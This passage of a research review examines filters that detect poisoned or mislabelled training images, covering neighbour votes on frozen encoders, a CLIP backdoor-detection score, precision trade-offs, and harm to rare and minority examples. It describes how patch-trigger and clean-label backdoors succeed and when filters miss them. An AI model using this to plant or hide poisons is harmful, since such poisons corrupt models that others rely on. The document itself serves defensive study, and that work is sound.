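All these results come from a single dataset, network design and number of wrong labels. Only one trigger worked as expected. A patch in one corner of the image succeeded only 32% of the time, whereas Jha and colleagues reported 99.9% for patches in all four corners.

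The encoder is probably the bigger limitation. DINOv2 never saw the poisoned labels, but it had learned from web images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour classifier on its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dey and Islam warn that the neighbourhoods the filter relies on may not form for medical scans, satellite images or industrial inspection images, none of which they tested.

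The encoder's accuracy also roughly indicates how much clean data the defence will delete. With a threshold of 0.5, the neighbour vote deleted about 1,600 clean images (3.3%) in the truck-to-deer attack and 1,700 (3.5%) in the dog-to-cat attack. These rates are close to the encoder's error rate of 3.7%. If the same relationship holds elsewhere, a defender whose encoder misclassifies a fifth of the scans in a medical dataset could delete about a fifth of the clean ones.

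### When the label is right

The frozen-feature filters work on FLIP because the image and label disagree. If a truck is labelled "deer", an encoder that never learned that label still places it among other trucks, so the neighbour vote contradicts the label. A clean-label poison has a correct label, such as a dog labelled "dog". An independent encoder that recognises dogs reliably will usually place it among other dogs, so its neighbours agree with the label. A more accurate encoder makes this agreement more likely.

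For feature collisions, an independent encoder may be the wrong choice. The attacker designs the poison to lie beside the target in one encoder's feature space, where a neighbour vote can catch it. In another encoder's feature space, the alteration may hardly move the image, leaving it among the dogs. In the benchmark that Aghakhani and colleagues cite, such attacks rarely worked against encoders the attacker didn't have, which suggests that the poisons often don't land near the target in those feature spaces. The defender should therefore check the features that the final classifier will use.

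Clean-label backdoors may be harder to find with a frozen encoder, because only a network trained on the poisons links the trigger to the class. In tests by Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE found clean-label poisons using features from such a network. A frozen encoder may register a conspicuous trigger, but it hasn't learned to associate the trigger with the class. This is an inference from how the scores work, since Dey and Islam didn't test any clean-label poisons. The filter by Han and colleagues did find such poisons with a frozen encoder, but it needed confirmed poisons for comparison.

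### Captions instead of labels

Some training data has no class labels. CLIP models, for example, learn from images and their captions. They use one encoder for images and another for text, and training gives an image and its caption similar vectors. A filter for such data can't measure distance from class centroids or count labels.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked for poisons among the 2.3 million captioned web images they could still download from the CC3M dataset. They took the features from a CLIP model trained on the poisoned data. For each image, they drew a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measured the distance to the 16th-nearest vector in the batch. A refined score divides this distance by each neighbour's own 16th-nearest distance and averages the results, so it is high for an image that is more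 isolated than its neighbours.

The random batches are important because poisons with the same trigger lie close together, so a filter for isolated points would normally miss them. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 poisons on average, so a poison is usually the only one in its batch and lies far from everything else. The method weakens as poisons become more common. With 10% of the data poisoned, the refined score's AUROC fell to 0.63, but using 256 neighbours instead of 16 restored it to almost 1.

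Features from a poisoned model work well here because the model has learned the trigger and so sets triggered images apart from the others. The score measures that separation, not whether an image fits its caption. Activation clustering did better on poisoned features for much the same reason.

The table shows results for the refined score when the trigger is a small patch. In the clean-label version, the attacker puts the patch only on images whose captions already mention the target, a banana.

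| Captions | Image encoder | Attack success | AUROC | Clean images lost to catch 95% of the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.999 | 0.25% |
| Unchanged (clean-label) | ResNet-50 | 95% | 0.971 | 11% |
| Changed | ViT-B/16 | 99.8% | 0.964 | 23% |
| Unchanged (clean-label) | ViT-B/16 | 19% | 0.715 | 79% |

Poisons are so rare in this data that even a detector with an excellent AUROC can produce many false positives. In the first row, it flags nearly 6,000 clean images to catch about 220 poisons, and in the second, about 260,000 to catch about 1,500. The poisons in the last row may be hard to find partly because the model had learned little about the trigger. That can't explain the third row, where the attack worked almost every time, so the encoder's design seems to matter too. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training whichever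 model the developer wants.

They also deleted the most suspicious 10% of the data, using a closely related score, and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. Neither patch attack worked on the new models, whether the captions were changed or not. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2% and from 17.1% to 16.7%. Two other attacks still worked some of the time. One used a photo filter as its trigger and succeeded 9.6% of the time, and the other combined three triggers with different targets and succeeded 15% of the time.

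Deleting so much data did little harm, partly because some of it was useless. Many links had expired and led to a notice that the image was no longer available. The researchers also found pictures of birthday cakes with number candles among the highest-scoring images in the original dataset, where they appear 798 times with the same caption. They reconstructed a pattern from a model trained on this data, and adding it to ImageNet photographs made the model match 92% of them to the cake caption. The cake pictures had much the same effect as a backdoor, though nobody is known to have planted them.

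Training the model that supplied the features took about 100 processor-hours, and scoring the whole dataset then took 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own filter by training the model to give poisons low scores, but the filter worked even better. An attacker who only supplies data can't change the training this way and would instead have to choose poisons that look less isolated. Huang and colleagues didn't test such poisons.

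## How many honest examples are discarded, and which ones?

Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains 50 poisons, and a filter deletes 1% of the images and catches half of the poisons. Of the 500 images it deletes, 25 are poisons and 475 are honest, so its precision is 5%. In general,

precision = recall × (poisons' share of the data) / (share of the data deleted),

which here is 0.5 × 0.001 / 0.01. A better score helps less than one might expect. A filter that ranked every poison above every honest image would still delete 450 honest images, because its budget is ten times the number of poisons.

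The defender could delete fewer images. But to still catch half of the poisons, and for half of the deleted images to be poisons, the filter could delete only 25 of the 49,950 honest images, or about one in 2,000. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would be about 3.3 standard deviations above their mean, and half of the poisons would have to score above it.

### Deletions without an attack

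A 1% quantile threshold removes 500 images from a clean set of 50,000. The rule that Shah and colleagues use for crop data flags scores more than four median absolute deviations above the median. If the scores of clean examples followed a normal distribution, this rule would flag about 0.35% of them, or 175 out of 50,000.

A filter that chooses its own threshold can also delete far more images than a fixed quota would. In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary label errors. They trained a network on the faulty labels, then measured the share of each image's neighbours that had a different label and the image's distance from the nearest cluster centre. They fitted a mixture of two groups to these measurements and deleted the group with the higher share of differently labelled neighbours. The table shows their results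 on ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 training images, after they changed a known share of the labels at random. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Labels changed | Recall | Precision | Correctly labelled images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 20.3% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| 20% | 99.7% | 63.3% | 14.5% |
| 40% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 2.9% |

Precision rises partly because there are more wrong labels to find, but the filter also deletes a much smaller share of the correctly labelled images when errors are common. Fang and colleagues explain that many wrong labels form a large, distinct group that the mixture model can easily find. With few errors, the second group fills up with correctly labelled images that are hard to classify. At 5% errors, the filter deleted about 25,000 correctly labelled images this way. With no errors, the procedure would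 still divide the data in two and delete one part.

### Which honest examples score badly

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for one kind of example. Suppose a class of 5,000 honest dog photographs includes 50 of a rare breed. Along one feature, the ordinary dogs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the rare breed has a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. A filter that deletes the 1% of images farthest from the class centre removes about 28 images of the rare breed (56%) and 22 of the other dogs (0.4%).

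A filter based on the centroid margin may delete different images. If the rare breed and the cats lie on opposite sides of the dog centre, the filter keeps the rare dogs because they are far from the cats, and instead deletes images near the boundary, such as blurred photographs or dogs that look like cats. If the rare breed lies towards the cats, both filters delete much of it.

Both filters also tend to delete honest labelling mistakes. A cat labelled "dog" has much the same position in feature space whether the label came from an annotator's mistake or an attacker. These deletions count as false positives because nobody planted the examples, but they usually improve the training data. Deleting correctly labelled dogs of a rare breed, however, may make the classifier worse at recognising that breed.

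### What a rare example is worth

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a way to estimate how much accuracy is lost by discarding rare honest examples. He treats each class as a mixture of subtypes, such as bird species photographed from various angles. In a dataset of n examples, some subtypes appear only once. If such a subtype makes up about 1/n of future inputs, learning from its only example reduces the error by roughly 1/n. If the subtype is much rarer, learning from the example barely reduces the error. A learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so it has to fit both kinds to get close to the lowest possible error.

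Feldman calculates how much a learner's error increases when it fails to fit some of its training examples. The 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. Each example the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that fitted none of the examples that are alone in their subtype would have an error about 7 percentage points higher.

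By the same estimate, if each of the 475 honest images in the opening example were the only one of its subtype, and the learner got that subtype wrong without it, the filter would add about 0.45 percentage points to the error. A developer could easily overlook such a small change in overall accuracy, even though all the added errors would be on rare subtypes. The estimate may be too high for real networks because it assumes that the learner can't work out a rare subtype's label from other examples. A network trained on many breeds of dog can often recognise an unfamiliar breed as a dog.

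If a cat labelled "dog" lies among hundreds of correctly labelled cats, the learner can infer the right label from them, and fitting the wrong one can only hurt. If an example has no similar examples, its own label is the best evidence available, provided that most labels are right. A filter should therefore tend to delete examples whose neighbours contradict their label and keep those that are merely isolated. Distance from the centroid doesn't separate these two cases, so a neighbour vote is the better test, though an imperfect one.

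Later work supports Feldman's account. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, repeats that a learner can't statistically distinguish mislabelled examples from useful examples of rare groups during training. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of their features. For instance, a model that has memorised one photograph of a rare breed and another of an unusual background might do better on a picture containing both.

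### Deleting the typical examples instead

Researchers who delete training examples to save computation often remove those closest to the centre, whereas a centroid filter removes the farthest. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) grouped ImageNet images into clusters in the feature space of a network trained without labels, then deleted the images closest to their nearest cluster centre. These images were nearly interchangeable, while the farthest ones looked odd. In another version, they measured distance from the average of each labelled class, as a centroid filter does. With either version, they could delete about 20% of the images with almost no loss of accuracy.

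Whether to keep the typical or the atypical examples depends on how much data there is. Sorscher and colleagues derived this for a simple linear classifier and found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10. With plenty of data, the model learns the typical cases easily and gains more from the atypical ones, which show where the boundary between classes lies. With little data, the model hasn't yet learned the typical cases, and keeping mostly atypical examples makes it perform worse than keeping a random selection would. A distance filter discards atypical examples, so if the labels are correct, it removes the more useful examples from a large dataset but the less useful ones from a small dataset.

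This kind of deletion has limits. Every score that Sorscher and colleagues tested made class imbalance worse, so they had to correct for it. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports that most score-based methods do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less. Keeping the atypical examples would also be risky in a poisoned dataset, because if all the poisons lie far from the centre, deleting the closest 20% of the data raises their share of the remaining data by a quarter.

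### Minority groups and poisons

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured what a poisoning defence does to a small group of honest examples. They trained a classifier to separate blond from non-blond people in CelebA, a set of 162,770 face photographs. Blond men make up 0.9% of the images. The poisons, another 1%, were photographs of non-blond men with a white square in one corner and the label "blond".

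The EPIC defence deletes examples with isolated gradients during training. It deleted images of blond men at about the same rate as poisons, and far fewer of the other images. To measure the harm, the researchers also ran one version that never deleted images of blond men and another that deleted them as early as possible. The table shows accuracy on whichever group the classifier handled worst, averaged over three runs.

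| Share of CelebA used | Minority images protected | EPIC as designed | Minority images deleted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 34.8% |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 37.7% |

The paper's main figure, a fall from 55% to 41%, comes from the smallest subset, which contained only about 150 blond men. On the full dataset, the fall was 2.3 points, less than the variation between runs. In the smallest subset, overall accuracy was 93.9% with the minority images protected and 94.0% without protection, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the harm. On Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 bird photographs, EPIC lowered the worst group's accuracy by 3 to 7 points, again with large variation between runs.

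These results don't directly apply to filters that use position in feature space. EPIC compares gradients. The tests also included STRIP, which examines how certain a trained model's outputs are, and several defences for shared training that limit or combine model updates. None of them measures distance from a class centroid or counts neighbours' labels.

Methods that try to help minority groups can amplify poisons. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, collects the images it misclassifies, and repeats those images many times when it trains a second model. On CelebA, it collected 97% of the blond men but also 99.9% of the poisons. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers removed the poisons from the repeated images. The attacker didn't need to know about the groups. When the poisons came from a whole class instead of one group, the attack still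 succeeded 91% or 97% of the time, depending on the class.

GEORGE, the method of this kind closest to a position-based filter, clusters the feature vectors within each class and gives small clusters more weight. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, where water birds photographed on land make up 1.2% of the images. The smallest cluster contained 93% of these birds, 98.5% of the poisons and 12.5% of the images from the largest groups. A filter that deleted this cluster would have removed nearly the whole minority group along with the poisons.

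However, the experiment made the poisons hard to separate from the minority group. The poisons were land birds on land, mislabelled "water bird", so they had the same background and label as the minority group. The features also came from a network trained on the poisoned data. A frozen encoder might have placed the poisons among the other land birds, but the researchers didn't test this.

They also proved a result about training loss in a task with two classes. If a model gives an image's true class a probability of 95%, the wrong label gets only 5%. So when an attacker mislabels images from the easiest group, the model gives the poisons' labels a lower average probability than the labels of any honest group. If the probabilities vary little within each group, the poisons nearly always have a higher loss than the minority images. A method that gives more weight to high-loss images then gives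 the most weight to the poisons. The same ordering helps a filter that deletes high-loss images, because a strict enough threshold could remove the poisons and keep most of the minority images. The proof covers only poisons with wrong labels.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried using EPIC to identify poisons so that JTT wouldn't repeat them. Bringing attack success on Waterbirds below 1% lowered accuracy on the worst group by more than 35 points. They suggest that defences with a trusted clean set might do better if the set contained enough examples of every group, but such a set is hard to collect.

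### When deleting honest mistakes helps

In experiments by Fang and colleagues, retraining on the filtered data often improved accuracy when many labels were wrong, with the largest gain on ImageNet-100 with 40% wrong labels. Accuracy fell in several cases where few labels were wrong or classes overlapped. The researchers suggest that the filter had deleted informative hard examples along with the mislabelled ones.

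Shah and colleagues found a similar limit in crop data. They trained a model to identify crops from satellite data in five regions, graded the flagged examples by how extreme their scores were, and tested ten treatments of those examples against no treatment. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each crop and then averages over crops, so a rare crop counts as much as a common one. With the stricter of two settings, the best treatment improved macro-F1 by 1.2 to 3.4 points in every region. Deleting every flagged example was the worst treatment on average, and deleting only the most extreme ones was among the best.

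These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Shah and colleagues trained each model only once per treatment and picked the best result in each region. Repeated runs without treatment differed by about 0.8 points. In a faster test with a simpler classifier and three runs, deleting every flagged example lowered macro-F1 by 1.1 points, while deleting only those with a confidence below 0.9 raised it by 0.7 points.

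Most of the improvement came from rare crops that are easy to confuse with others. In Southern Asia, the score for millet rose by 15 points, while scores for common crops hardly changed. Cleaning may have spared useful rare examples because the filter compares each example only with others of the same crop in the same area. If a group is too small for a reliable centre, even after being merged with neighbouring areas, the filter removes nothing from it.

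Shah and colleagues also correct for areas where the encoder can't separate the crops. They compare distances between classes with distances within them, and if the classes overlap heavily, they restore the flagged examples to full weight. The correction rarely took effect. It prevents a poor encoder from causing unnecessary deletions, but it can't find the label errors in those areas.

### Alternatives to deletion

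The defender can keep a suspicious example but reduce its influence on training. In the stricter setting of Shah and colleagues, an unflagged example has a weight of 1, and so does a flagged one with a score of up to 0.95. Above that, the weight falls towards a chosen minimum. If the minimum is 0, the weight is

exp(−0.23 · u / (1 − u)),

where u rises from 0 at a score of 0.95 to 1 at a score of 1. A score of 0.96 gives a weight of 0.94, and a score of 0.99 gives 0.40. This kind of weighting was among the best treatments for crop data, along with deleting only the most extreme examples. It suits honest data because a rare but correct example still contributes something.

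Giving poisoned points less weight may not be enough to stop an attack. In the truck-to-deer attack described earlier, 500 wrong labels worked nearly as well as 1,500. If reducing a poison's weight has about the same effect as removing some of the poisons, giving all 1,500 a third of their normal weight would achieve little. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, but they propose trying weighting and relabelling next because deleting more poisons eventually stopped helping in their experiments.

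Relabelling needs a much more precise filter than deletion does. Suppose the 25 poisons in the opening example have wrong labels and the 475 honest images have correct ones. If the defender gives all 500 the label of the nearest other class, at best 25 labels become right and 475 become wrong. Deletion would only lose those 475 images. At the 95% precision that Dey and Islam achieved in their easiest case, relabelling would correct far more labels than it damaged. Relabelling can't repair a clean-label poison, because its label is already correct.

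A filter with low precision can still be useful if a person reviews the images it flags. At 5% precision, the reviewer finds one poisoned image in every 20 flagged, compared with one in every 1,000 chosen at random. Checking all 500 flagged images might take a few hours, and the reviewer could return the honest ones to the training set.

Reviewing flagged points only works if the reviewer can recognise the problem. Shah and colleagues had an annotator compare flagged points with satellite images. Among about 200 points from crop classes, the annotator found none that the filter had clearly flagged by mistake, but was unsure about 18% to 63% of them, depending on the class and how extreme the scores were. For shrubland, 12 of 32 flagged points looked correctly labelled. The annotator also had less information than the filter, whose features summarise measurements over a whole year. Clean-label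 poisons are even harder to review, and professional annotators missed most of them in the test that Han and colleagues cite.
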